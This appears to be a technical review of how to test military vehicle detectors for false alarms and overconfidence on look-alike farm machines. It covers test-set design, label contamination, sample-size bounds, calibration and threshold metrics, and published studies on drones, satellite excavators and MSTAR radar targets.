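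The drone test shows how distractors and targets can differ in apparent size. Phung and colleagues kept only distractors that filled 40% to 70% of the image width. Under their assumptions of a typical drone length of 0.3 metres and a 60-degree camera field of view, a drone would have to be about 0.4 to 0.65 metres from the camera to look that large. Two of their three distance groups held drones more than 5 metres away, which looked far smaller than the distractors. The 88.0% rate for helicopters may not hold for helicopters that appear as small as a distant drone, especially since low-quality helicopter images caused fewer false alarms than sharp ones.

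Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that images collected separately from the familiar ones may differ from them in ways unrelated to class, which makes the two sets easier to tell apart. If the harvesters come from dealers' advertisements and the tanks from news photographs, a detector may give the harvesters low scores because of the clean paint and studio lighting. The safest remedy is to photograph both with the same camera.

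### Control groups and crossed backgrounds

Four control groups help to explain a false alarm rate on farm machines:

| Control group | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Real military vehicles | Does the detector find its targets under these conditions? |
| Ordinary cars | Does any vehicle cause false alarms? |
| Unrelated objects, such as barns and hay bales | Does any large object cause them? |
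| Empty fields | Does the background cause them by itself? |

The test set needs real military vehicles, because without them a detector that never reports anything would get a perfect result. In the drone test, the model's 0.33% false alarm rate on people is less impressive because it also missed 85.6% of the drones, in a mix weighted towards distant ones. The set also needs ordinary cars, to show whether resemblance to military vehicles is causing the false alarms. If the detector reports 14% of harvesters and 12% of cars as military, it has trouble with civilian vehicles in general.

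Bitterwolf and colleagues also recommend simple synthetic images, such as plain black or white ones, as "unit tests". Several OOD scores that worked well on photographs failed these tests. With one classifier, two of these scores rated every black image as familiar. Black frames are easy to add and resemble the output of a covered or broken camera.

The tester then includes each type of vehicle against each type of background. Suppose every harvester stands in a wheat field and every car in a car park, and the detector reports 20% of the harvesters and 2% of the cars as military. The wheat field could account for the whole difference. The background is responsible if cars in wheat fields are also reported as military about 20% of the time, and the vehicle is responsible if the rates stay at 20% for harvesters and 2% for cars in both places. The test set also needs real military vehicles in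 both places, because otherwise the detector's success with them may depend on the background.

Phung and colleagues used 500 drone images for each combination of three distances and three backgrounds. For drones within 5 metres, average precision was 78.9% against the sky but 23.6% in urban scenes. They tried to keep the distractors' backgrounds comparable but reported the distractor results only by object type, so the sky behind the helicopters may have contributed to the 88.0%.

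### Targets hidden in the look-alike images

A photograph labelled "tractor" may also show a tank. In 2022, news outlets published pictures of Ukrainian tractors towing abandoned Russian armoured vehicles. If the tester counts every military vehicle detected in a tractor picture as a false alarm, a detector that correctly finds the towed vehicle scores worse than one that misses it.

Published test sets often contain objects from classes they are meant to exclude. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of eleven sets that were supposed to contain no ImageNet-1k objects. Leaving out unclear cases, they found such objects in 2.5% of the images in the cleanest set and 59.5% in the worst. Some sets had classes that overlapped with ImageNet-1k, such as "hayfield", which overlaps with "hay". Comparing class lists can reveal these overlaps. Other objects were there by accident,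 such as plates in photographs of table knives, and someone has to look at the images to find them.

Removing the contaminated images, which contained objects the detector was trained to find, cut some measured error rates by more than half. In one set, such images accounted for over 85% of a strong method's apparent errors.

Wu and colleagues found the same problem in a standard test for object detectors. They used a model that recognises more than 500 categories to search 1,852 images for objects that should not have been there. It found 220 in 104 images, or 5.6% of the set. These objects made up 12.75% of those reported by a detector trained on everyday classes and 13.77% of those reported by one trained on driving scenes. The paper summarises these shares as up to 13%. The unwanted objects raised the measured error rates of OOD filtering by 9.85 and 5.58 percentage points respectively.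 The counts are estimates because a model did the searching.

The share of reported objects is larger than the share of images partly because detectors are good at finding the classes they learned. If the test set contains N objects from those classes by mistake, and a detector finds each with probability α, it will produce about αN apparent false alarms, so a better detector produces more of them. With 220 objects and a probability of 0.9, the detector would produce about 198.

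Images used as familiar examples can also contain objects of untrained classes. Wu and colleagues estimated that 16.52% of the driving images used this way, and 8.69% of the everyday ones, contained at least one such object. A military test set would have this problem if its tank pictures had tractors in the background. The tester can avoid both problems by drawing a labelled box around every vehicle instead of giving the whole picture one label.

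Automatic screening can remove the wrong images. Wu and colleagues built a tool that uses a second detector to search each candidate image for the trained classes by name. The tool discards the image if any detection scores at least 0.25, and a human check is optional. With farm machines, the second detector might mistake a harvester for a tank, causing the tool to discard a picture the test needs. A tester can use such a tool to flag images, but a person should decide which ones to remove. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that clean and difficult test sets require manual checking, because a program able to do the job would already have solved the problem being tested.

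### Labelling and hard cases

A single human check isn't enough either. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 474 images that earlier annotators had marked as belonging to no ImageNet-1k class. They confirmed that label for only 205 images. Another 197 contained an object from an ImageNet-1k class, and 72 remained ambiguous.

Their labelling procedure would suit a farm-vehicle test. Two annotators independently label each image unfamiliar, familiar or ambiguous, and any label they agree on is final. If they disagree, a third annotator joins them, and the image is labelled ambiguous unless all three then agree. Annotators for a look-alike test should not see the tested detector's output, because it could influence their decisions.

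Dropping ambiguous images makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. Rozumnyi and colleagues left out 980 of 2,597 images because they were ambiguous. In a farm-vehicle test, many of the ambiguous images would show distant or half-hidden machines, which may be common where the detector is used. The tester can keep these images if the vehicle's identity is known from another source, such as the photographer's notes or a closer frame from the same video.

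Some vehicles are hard to label even in a perfect photograph. For example, an army may own an ordinary farm tractor and paint it green, but a photograph can't show who owns it. If the target class is "armoured vehicle", the tractor is a look-alike no matter who owns it. If the class covers everything an army uses, the correct label is uncertain.

A detector that reports a converted military vehicle as military has recognised the vehicle correctly but may be wrong about its use. For example, civilian rescue teams also use the Bv 206, a Swedish tracked carrier built for the military.

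Bitterwolf and colleagues excluded any object that could reasonably be read as belonging to a trained class. For example, they rejected Sumatran orangutans because "orangutan" was one of the class's names, even though its scientific name referred only to the Bornean species. Under the same rule, the main false alarm rate excludes converted carriers, and it also excludes army-owned tractors if the class definition doesn't settle their label. Separate results for these vehicles are still useful because operators need to know how the detector classifies them.

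### Checking for leakage

Leakage occurs when test material was also used to train the detector. To find it, the tester searches for exact and near-duplicate images, then for images of the same vehicle taken on the same day or from the same video. Reverse image search can help trace where a picture came from.

Farm machines may also appear in the training images without labels. An unlabeled tractor behind a tank acts as an accidental hard negative, so tractors are no longer unfamiliar objects, even though they aren't on the class list. The tester should count the farm machines in the training images and report the number.

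Exposure during earlier training on a general photograph collection is harder to rule out, but it may matter less. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that training first on a larger collection did not help substantially more with the NINCO classes that overlapped with that collection than with the other classes. They tested classifiers, not detectors, so a tester should still record the data used to train the detector's original network.

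### How many vehicles?

Suppose a detector causes no false alarms on 300 independent harvesters. If its true false alarm rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The test therefore supports the claim that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%. With no false alarms, a 1% bound for each of five machine types requires about 1,500 vehicles in all, while a 5% bound requires 295, or 59 per type.

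These numbers assume that every photograph adds independent evidence. Twenty pictures of the same harvester share its shape, paint and often its background. A common approximation for the effective number of photographs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of photographs, m is the number per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between results for the same vehicle. It is 0 if photographs of one vehicle vary as much as photographs of different ones, and 1 if they all cause a false alarm or none do. For 300 photographs of 15 vehicles with no false alarms, the bound depends heavily on ρ:

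| Correlation ρ | Effective photographs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 10% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

With no false alarms at all, the data can't show what ρ is. The cautious choice is to count vehicles and report 18%.

When false alarms do occur, the standard error of the measured rate p is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of independent vehicles. For 30 false alarms on 300 vehicles, the rate is 10%, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Rozumnyi and colleagues used this formula to show that their 655 images were enough to estimate an error rate to within 3.9 points. Independence is more plausible for their images, which cover 522 different classes, than for frames from a few farm videos. Phung and colleagues kept only one video frame per second because neighbouring frames hardly differed, but at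 that rate a one-minute clip would still yield 60 pictures of the same object.

### Where the images can come from

No single public collection considered here meets all these needs. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes MilCivVeh, which researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO assembled from public online sources. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. It could supply targets and ordinary cars, but it has no farm-vehicle class. The researchers acknowledge that it is small, lacks variety and shows vehicles at unrealistically large sizes.

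The much larger *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) combines 423,798 frames from eleven collections of driving images, with labels for 90 rare classes, including harvesters, tractors, agricultural trailers and military vehicles. Annotators inspected every frame, and each image went through at least two reviews. Because the farm and military vehicles come from the same collections, the tester can match them by camera and country.

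SearchAD has fewer useful images than its size suggests. Thirty of its classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and Embacher and colleagues describe the harvester class as very rare. Many objects are small, and some frames come from the same video. The images were taken from public roads, so the military vehicles are probably more often lorries than tanks. Several of the source collections are also popular for training detectors, so a detector may have already seen some of the test images in training.

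Text search can find more candidates in other collections, but it can't label them. The best ready-made search method in the SearchAD study achieved a mean average precision of only 14.27% across the 90 classes. Another method ranked a picture of a harvester second in a search for tractors.

Taking new photographs gives the tester the most control. Farms, dealers and agricultural shows have many different machines, and the tester can record the make, distance and angle of each. Photographing military vehicles in matching fields is much harder to arrange, so some combinations of vehicle and setting may have no photographs.

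Synthetic images can fill those gaps. Phung and colleagues found no photographs of drones more than 15 metres away in urban scenes, so they used the Unity game engine to place a 3D drone in front of background pictures. The software also generated the bounding boxes. The model's average precision on these images was 0.12%, but the rendering may have contributed to the poor result, along with the distance and the background.

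A tester can check whether rendering affects the detector by rendering tanks and harvesters in scenes that also exist as real photographs. If the detector finds 90% of the real tanks but only 60% of the rendered ones, a low false alarm rate on rendered harvesters may also be due to the rendering.

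## Which numbers show overconfidence?

To show that a detector is overconfident, a tester compares its confidence scores with the share of its detections that are correct. That share depends on the mix of farm and military vehicles in the test. The false alarm rate and the scores of the false alarms are easier to measure because they require only farm vehicles.

Suppose a tester shows a detector 500 different farm vehicles and 500 different military vehicles under matching conditions. For each vehicle, the tester records the highest military score the detector gives it, or zero if the detector draws no box. The operating threshold is 0.5.

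| Military score | Military vehicles | Farm vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 25 | 400 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 25 | 40 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 98 | 22 |
| 0.9 and above | 328 | 32 |

In the top three bands, the mean scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 for both kinds of vehicle.

### False alarms at the operating threshold

The false alarm rate at a threshold t is

$$F(t) = \frac{\text{farm vehicles with a military score of at least } t}{\text{farm vehicles shown}}$$

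At 0.5, the detector reports 60 of the 500 farm vehicles as military, a rate of 12%. The Wilson interval gives the uncertainty of a rate p measured on n vehicles:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from 9.4% to 15.1%. This type of interval never extends below zero, while one from the simpler standard-error formula can when false alarms are rare.

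The formula counts vehicles, so two boxes labeled military on one harvester count as one false alarm. The tester also needs a rule for deciding whether a box belongs to a vehicle. Testers usually measure this with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the detected box and the hand-drawn box, divided by the total area the two cover. A common rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

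That rule works poorly for small vehicles. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared images from drones, argues that IoU itself is unreliable at such sizes. For a vehicle 14 pixels long and 6 wide, a correctly sized box placed two pixels too high has an IoU of 0.5. The same shift gives an IoU of 0.94 for a vehicle ten times as long and wide. A strict rule could therefore leave false alarms on distant harvesters out of the count. A simple alternative is to count any box labelled as a military vehicle whose centre lies on the farm vehicle.

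The 60 false alarms have a mean score of 0.86, but the mean alone doesn't show how many of them a higher threshold would remove. If all 60 scored exactly 0.86, a threshold of 0.9 would remove them all. In this test, 32 would remain, for a false alarm rate of 6.4%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would also reduce recall, the share of military vehicles that the detector reports, from 90% to 66%. The tester should therefore publish the distribution of the scores as well as their mean.

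### How many alarms are correct?

Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct. If R is the recall, F the false alarm rate and r the number of farm vehicles for each military one, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R}{R + rF}$$

In the test, r is 1 and precision is 0.9/1.02, or 88%. In an area with 20 farm vehicles for each military one, the detector would raise 90 correct alarms and 240 false ones for every 100 military vehicles and 2,000 farm vehicles, so only 27% of its alarms would be correct. The uncertainty in the false alarm rate alone puts this figure between 23% and 32%.

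Raising the threshold to 0.9 improves precision only to 34%, because the detector also loses many of its correct alarms. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the original recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 12% to 0.5%. These figures leave out false alarms on cars, buildings and empty fields, which would lower precision further.

### A good AUROC and a poor threshold

For a military vehicle m and a farm vehicle f chosen at random, AUROC is

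$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_m > s_f) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_m = s_f)$$

The table gives an AUROC of about 0.92, assuming that when a military vehicle and a farm vehicle are in the same score band, each is equally likely to have the higher score. This looks good, even though 73% of the detector's alarms would be false in the field. It is high mainly because 400 of the farm vehicles score below 0.3, so they score lower than the military vehicle in nearly every pair. The 60 farm vehicles that cause false alarms have little effect on it.

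AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an engineer replaced every score with its square root, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but every vehicle that had scored 0.25 or more would score at least 0.5. False alarms at the operating threshold would rise from 60 to at least 100. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, because it always compares one military vehicle with one farm vehicle.

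In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a method for flagging unfamiliar images, with a network trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN's AUROC was 89.9% on photographs of house numbers. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, it missed 50.9% of the house numbers but only 4.3% of the images from tinyImageNet, another unfamiliar set. Another method, SNGP, missed fewer of the house numbers (5.0%) than of the tinyImageNet images (14.1%).

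Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing one threshold without using the test images, then reporting the error rates at that threshold for every test set. They also propose a measure called AUTC, which averages the two error rates over all thresholds and rewards scores close to 0 or 1. They acknowledge that rewarding such scores may be undesirable if the scores are meant to be calibrated. For example, a calibrated detector should give a score of 0.5 to a blurred vehicle that is equally likely to be a tank or a tractor.

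Many papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall. In this test, the tester would lower the threshold to 0.3, where the detector reports 475 of the 500 military vehicles. It also reports 100 farm vehicles as military, so FPR95 is 20%. This is the false alarm rate at a threshold that the operator doesn't use.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers also differ in which class they treat as positive. If farm vehicles are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of military vehicles rejected at the threshold that rejects 95% of farm vehicles. With scores evenly mixed within the top band, that share is about 49%. The same detector can have an FPR95 of 20% or 49%, depending on which class is positive.

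AUROC also depends on whether the tester calculates it over vehicles or over reported boxes. Montoya and colleagues point out that the usual calculation for object detectors includes only boxes above the operating threshold, so objects without a box don't count. In the example, AUROC is only about 0.60 over the 450 correct detections and 60 false alarms. The detector separates most farm vehicles from military ones, but among the alarms it raises, its scores separate correct from false only slightly better than chance. The 0.60 figure is therefore more useful to an operator deciding which alarms to trust.

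### Counting errors on unknown objects

Researchers who study detectors in scenes with unknown objects often use two other measures. One is absolute open-set error (A-OSE), the number of unknown objects that a detector reports as a trained class. In the example, A-OSE is 60 at the operating threshold but would be 100 at a threshold of 0.3.

Wilderness impact (WI) measures how much the unknown objects reduce precision. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, write it as

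$$\text{WI} = \frac{P_K}{P_{K\cup U}} - 1 = \frac{\text{A-OSE}}{TP_K + FP_K}$$

Here $P_K$ is precision without the unknown objects and $P_{K\cup U}$ is precision with them. $TP_K$ and $FP_K$ are the numbers of correct and false detections without the unknown objects. If the only false alarms in the example are on farm vehicles, WI is 60/450, or 0.13. With 20 farm vehicles for each military one, WI rises to 2.67 for the same detector.

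Hosoya and colleagues criticise A-OSE and WI because each describes a single threshold. Studies usually count A-OSE at a score of at least 0.05, much lower than most operators would use, and measure WI at the threshold that gives 80% recall. When Hosoya and colleagues varied the threshold, the ranking of the methods changed.

A-OSE also has no denominator. In *Objects in Semantic Topology* (2021), the A-OSE of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, falls from 13,286 in the first stage of a test to 9,294 in the third. Each stage adds training classes, so the fall may partly reflect fewer unknown objects. To correct for this, Montoya and colleagues divide the count by the number of labelled unknown objects. In the example, this gives 60/500, or 12%, the same as the false alarm rate.

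### Calibration error

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, identifies 82 major ways to measure calibration. The most familiar is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions it contains.

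Detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) replaces accuracy with precision:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_j - \text{precision}_j\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of detections, $n_j$ the number in bin j and $\bar{p}_j$ their mean score. The result for the example depends heavily on the mix of vehicles:

| Mean score in bin | Correct, equal numbers | Correct, 20 farm vehicles per military one |
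|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 91% | 34% |
| D-ECE | 4.3% | 60% |

With equal numbers of farm and military vehicles, the mean score of all detections is 0.89 and 88% are correct, so the detector seems almost perfectly calibrated. With 20 farm vehicles for each military one, the mean score is 0.87 but only 27% of detections are correct.

D-ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. With equal numbers, the detector is underconfident in the 0.6 bin and slightly overconfident in the 0.95 bin. Showing overconfidence requires the signed difference in each bin, because over- and underconfidence can cancel out in an overall average.

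The threshold also affects D-ECE. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that a detector with the worst D-ECE at the common threshold of 0.30 had the best at 0.70. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) notes that missed targets don't affect D-ECE. A detector that reported only one tank, correctly and with a score of 1, would have a perfect D-ECE even if it missed 499 others.

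Lane recommends estimating the uncertainty of a calibration measure, for example by bootstrapping. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. Doing this many times shows how much the measure varies by chance. If the test has several photographs of each vehicle, the tester should draw vehicles at random and include all the photographs of each one, instead of drawing single photographs.

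Improving a detector's calibration does not necessarily improve its AUROC. Engineers often recalibrate a detector by applying a function that raises or lowers scores without changing their order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that such recalibration does little to improve which predictions a classifier withholds, because it rarely changes their ranking. Recalibration could bring the example's scores closer to 27% for use in the field, but the false alarms would still be ranked among the correct detections.

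### Why look-alikes alone cannot show miscalibration

Suppose a detector gives 100 blurred vehicles a score of 0.8 for "military", and 80 of them are military and 20 are tractors. The detector is perfectly calibrated on this group. If a tester then uses only the 20 tractors, the same detector is wrong every time with a score of 0.8. It looks badly overconfident because the tester has selected only the cases in which it was wrong.

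The formula for D-ECE makes the problem clear. In a set that contains only farm vehicles, precision is zero in every bin, so

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bar{p}_j = \bar{p}$$

D-ECE is then the mean score of the false alarms, which is 0.86 in the invented test. With an operating threshold of 0.5, any detector that produces at least one false alarm gets a D-ECE of 0.5 or more on such a set, however well calibrated it is in use. A tester can say that the detector makes confident errors on 12% of farm vehicles, but not that it is miscalibrated.

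To claim miscalibration, a tester needs matched military vehicles and a stated ratio of farm to military vehicles. Studying a ratio of 20 to 1 doesn't require photographs of 10,000 farm vehicles, because the tester can count each of the 500 in the example 20 times. This weighting gives the percentages for that ratio but adds no evidence, so the uncertainty is still based on 500 farm vehicles.

Testers can also check calibration in smaller groups if they group the images by a visible feature instead of by the correct answer. Lane describes a diagram that divides each confidence bin this way to reveal errors that cancel out. Suppose the detector also gives a score of 0.8 to each of 100 sharp photographs, 80 of tanks and 20 of harvesters. It is calibrated on the whole group, but a person can see a header on every harvester and on none of the tanks. Among vehicles with a header, the detector's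 mean score is 0.8 and it is never correct. This is good evidence of overconfidence, because the detector fails to use information in the photographs. In the blurred images, by contrast, no visible feature separates the tractors from the tanks. Testers still need tanks in the sharp set to show that the header distinguishes harvesters from tanks.

A calibration result may not hold for other images either. Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Its D-ECE was 12.8 percentage points before recalibration and 1.3 after they fitted the correction on other COCO images. When they fitted it on a different collection, D-ECE was 14.2, worse than with no correction.

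### Self-Aware Object Detection

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) combines several of these measurements in one framework. A self-aware detector first accepts or rejects a whole image. If it accepts the image, it must detect objects accurately and give calibrated confidence scores, including under conditions such as fog or noise.

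The detector averages the uncertainties (one minus the score) of its three most confident detections and rejects the image if the average exceeds a limit. Oksuz and colleagues had no unfamiliar images for setting this limit, so they made substitutes by blacking out the labelled objects in familiar ones.

Balanced accuracy, one of the framework's three basic measures, rates the decision to accept or reject. The paper defines it as the harmonic mean of the true and false positive rates, but the second term should presumably be one minus the false positive rate, since otherwise a perfect detector would score zero. The harmonic mean is low whenever either term is low, so a detector can't score well by accepting everything.

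Localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) compares each score with both the class and the position of the box. For each class, it is

$$\text{LaECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_j - \text{precision}_j \times \overline{\text{IoU}}_j\bigr|$$

where $\overline{\text{IoU}}_j$ is the average IoU of the correct detections in bin j. The final figure is the average over all classes. If a detector's scores average 0.9, its precision is 90% and its boxes have an average IoU of 0.8, D-ECE counts it as calibrated. LaECE counts it as overconfident by 18 percentage points, because the target is 0.72. A tester who uses LaECE therefore needs to check whether an apparent overconfidence comes from loose boxes or from harvesters.

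The third measure, localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), combines false alarms, missed objects and badly placed boxes:

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + \sum_{TP}(1-q_i)}{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + N_{TP}}$$

FP is the number of false alarms, FN the number of missed objects and TP the number of correct detections. $q_i$ rises from 0 for a barely acceptable box to 1 for a perfect one. If all the boxes are perfect, the invented test has an LRP of 110/560, or about 20%.

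Oksuz and colleagues take the harmonic mean of 1 − LRP and 1 − LaECE, once for ordinary images and once for altered ones. They then take the harmonic mean of those two results and balanced accuracy to get the overall score, called detection awareness quality.

They criticise earlier studies for testing calibration, unfamiliar objects or changed conditions separately, often with only 1,000 to 2,000 unfamiliar images. Their test sets have 45,000 familiar images and 110,000 unfamiliar ones. They also argue that "out-of-distribution" is poorly defined for a single detection because training images contain many unlabelled objects, so they judge whether whole images are unfamiliar.

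Boxes with very low scores, which many detectors produce in large numbers, can also distort D-ECE. When Oksuz and colleagues added dummy boxes with a score of zero to real results, average precision stayed the same but the detectors looked better calibrated. In the invented test, 5,000 such boxes would reduce D-ECE from 4.3% to 0.4%. Oksuz and colleagues therefore apply a score threshold before measuring calibration.

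The framework is less suited to look-alikes. It penalises a detector for accepting an unfamiliar image, even if the detector correctly draws no box around a harvester. It also uses confidence scores to decide whether to reject an image, and look-alikes inflate those scores. If a detector reports three harvesters as military vehicles, each with a confidence of 0.95, the image's uncertainty is only 0.05, so the detector would almost certainly accept it.

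The overall score can also obscure why a result is poor. The best detector on everyday objects scored 43.5% overall, although its balanced accuracy was 88.9%. The total was low because of its accuracy and calibration, at 41.7% on ordinary images and 29.6% on altered ones. Balanced accuracy also combines near and far objects, which obscures a difference between them: all four detectors on that test were much worse at separating familiar objects from near ones than from far ones.

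### What a test report should state

The following items are the minimum for another tester to check a claim of overconfidence, with the invented test as an example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target class, types of farm machine and number of different vehicles | "Military vehicle"; 500 farm vehicles, listed by type |
| Operating threshold and how the tester chose it | 0.5, chosen on separate images |
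| False alarm count, rate and interval | 60 of 500; 12% (9.4% to 15.1%) |
| Recall on matched military vehicles at the same threshold | 450 of 500; 90% |
| Scores of the false alarms | Mean 0.86; 32 of 60 at 0.9 or above |
| Assumed mix and precision | 20 farm vehicles per military one; 27% |
| Calibration error, with its mix and bins | D-ECE 60% at 20 to 1, in three bins; scores too high in all three |
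| Rule for matching boxes to vehicles | Centre of the box lies on the vehicle |

A tester without real military vehicles cannot fill in the rows for recall, precision and calibration, and should report confident errors instead of overconfidence.

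## What have tests on vehicles found?

No published study appears to have tested a military vehicle detector on farm vehicles. In the closest result, a detector trained to find excavators in satellite images of building sites also reported ground graders, which were not among its classes. Radar tests have used a set of military vehicles that includes one bulldozer, and a few recent studies use photographs of both military and civilian vehicles. These studies show that vehicle detectors and classifiers make look-alike errors, but they don't show that the confidence scores are too high, because none of them gives the scores of false alarms on civilian vehicles.

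### Excavators and ground graders

*Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (Pritt, 2020) used xView, a public set of about 1,000 satellite images in which each pixel covers 0.3 metres of ground. An excavator has a digging arm and a ground grader has a long frame with a blade for levelling earth, but the two look much alike from above at this resolution, where a machine seven metres long spans about 23 pixels.

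Pritt first trained a network to sort small image windows into two classes, "excavator" and "false detection". Windows for the second class came from random places in the images. xView has only 83 labelled graders, so few of those windows, if any, would have contained one, and the network had almost no examples showing it that a grader is not an excavator. To turn the network into a detector, Pritt moved a window across each image, kept the positions that scored above a threshold and removed overlapping ones.

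The detector found 50 of 56 excavators and raised 12 false alarms, which gives a recall of 89% (Pritt calls it "accuracy") and a precision of 81%. Many of the false alarms were graders, including all three in a close-up of an airport construction site. Pritt then retrained the network with graders as a third class. Recall rose to 95% and precision to 91%. In the close-up, the three false alarms disappeared and the detector found four excavators it had missed.

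If both tests used the same images, the new percentages correspond to about 53 excavators found and five false alarms. These counts are small and come from two training runs, so some of the improvement may be chance. The drop in false alarms is expected once graders have their own label. The gain in recall is harder to attribute to the new class, and may have come from the retraining itself or from a different threshold.

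Graders can be hard to recognise even when they have their own class. Pritt also trained a network on all 60 xView classes plus "false detection", and it detected graders with only 24% precision and 37% recall. It labelled a quarter of the graders as front loaders or bulldozers. Eighty-three examples were too few for that network to identify graders reliably, but a similar number apparently stopped many graders from being reported as excavators. A look-alike class may therefore be useful even if the detector often mislabels the look-alikes.

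Pritt doesn't report the graders' scores or how many graders were in the test images, so the study has no false alarm rate for them. Pritt set the threshold three standard deviations below the network's average score on validation images. If the average were 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.1, the threshold would be 0.65, and a grader that scored 0.7 would count the same as one that scored 0.99.

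Pritt's aircraft detector made an error that fits the explanation based on shared parts. It reported an extra aeroplane in a window that contained only the wing tips of two neighbouring aeroplanes, and Pritt concluded that the tips gave the network enough features for a high score. But in another image, it found all nine aeroplanes and did not mistake any of the jetways, the covered boarding bridges that resemble wings, for aeroplanes.

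### One bulldozer among the radar targets

Most public radar tests of vehicle recognition use MSTAR, a set of images that the US military released in the late 1990s. Its ten vehicle types include tanks, armoured carriers and a military lorry. The closest to a farm machine is the D7, which *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) captions as "a tracked medium tractor bulldozer".

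The network in *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that mistook some T-72 tanks for D7 bulldozers recognised every D7 correctly, so the confusion caused missed tanks but no false alarms on the bulldozer. This is weak evidence about look-alikes, because the network had learned the D7 as a class. It also covers only one bulldozer, since the 2026 study lists all 299 training images and 274 test images of the D7 under one serial number. The radar pointed down at 17° for the training images and 15° for the test images, so the test measures whether a network can recognise the same bulldozer from a slightly different angle.

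A network can also do well on MSTAR by recognising the ground. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on images with the vehicle blanked out. In MSTAR, this left only a frame 16 pixels wide around the edge. Shaya ran the same experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 models of civilian car, van, bus, lorry and special vehicle:

| Input | MSTAR accuracy | ATRNet-STAR accuracy |
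|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Vehicle blanked out | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Everything except the vehicle area blanked out | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Chance | 10% | 2.5% |

Researchers have known about this shortcut in MSTAR since 2004, and Shaya's results show that the newer set, ATRNet-STAR, has it too. When the test images came from new scenes, accuracy fell to 30.8% with only the vehicle area visible and to 22.8% with whole images, because the background had become misleading. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than one pretrained on ordinary photographs.

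The shortcut could make a radar network look better at rejecting confusers than it is. The 2017 study described earlier used the BMP-2 and BTR-70 among its targets, and the 2S1 howitzer and ZIL-131 truck as confusers. In the 2026 list of MSTAR images, the BMP-2 and BTR-70 come from the first data collection and the 2S1 and ZIL-131 from the second. If the 2017 study used the same images, its network could have rejected some confusers because of the ground around them. A tester could check this by blanking out the vehicles and seeing whether the network still separates targets from confusers.

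### Leaving vehicles out of the training set

Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, tested radar classifiers on vehicle types that were not in their training data. For each run, seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types were chosen at random for training and the other three were held out. Inkawhich measured how well the highest softmax score separated the trained types from the held-out types and averaged the results over 250 runs.

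Some of the classifiers also trained on about 100,000 other radar images, 90% of them of ship-like targets, for which the correct output was an equal score for every class. The table gives the AUROC for classifiers with 25 training images per vehicle type:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Training with the other radar images |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out vehicle types | 0.817 | 0.840 |
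| Simulated vehicles, depending on the background | 0.525 to 0.683 | 0.872 to 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |

After ordinary training, random noise scored higher than a known vehicle in about 79% of pairs. The extra training almost eliminated that problem but barely helped with the held-out vehicles. Hein and colleagues similarly found that, with photographs, training on noise did little to reduce confidence on objects that resembled the trained classes. The number of training images mattered more than the extra training. With one image per type, AUROC for the held-out vehicles was 0.541 after ordinary training and 0.560 after the extra training, both close to chance.

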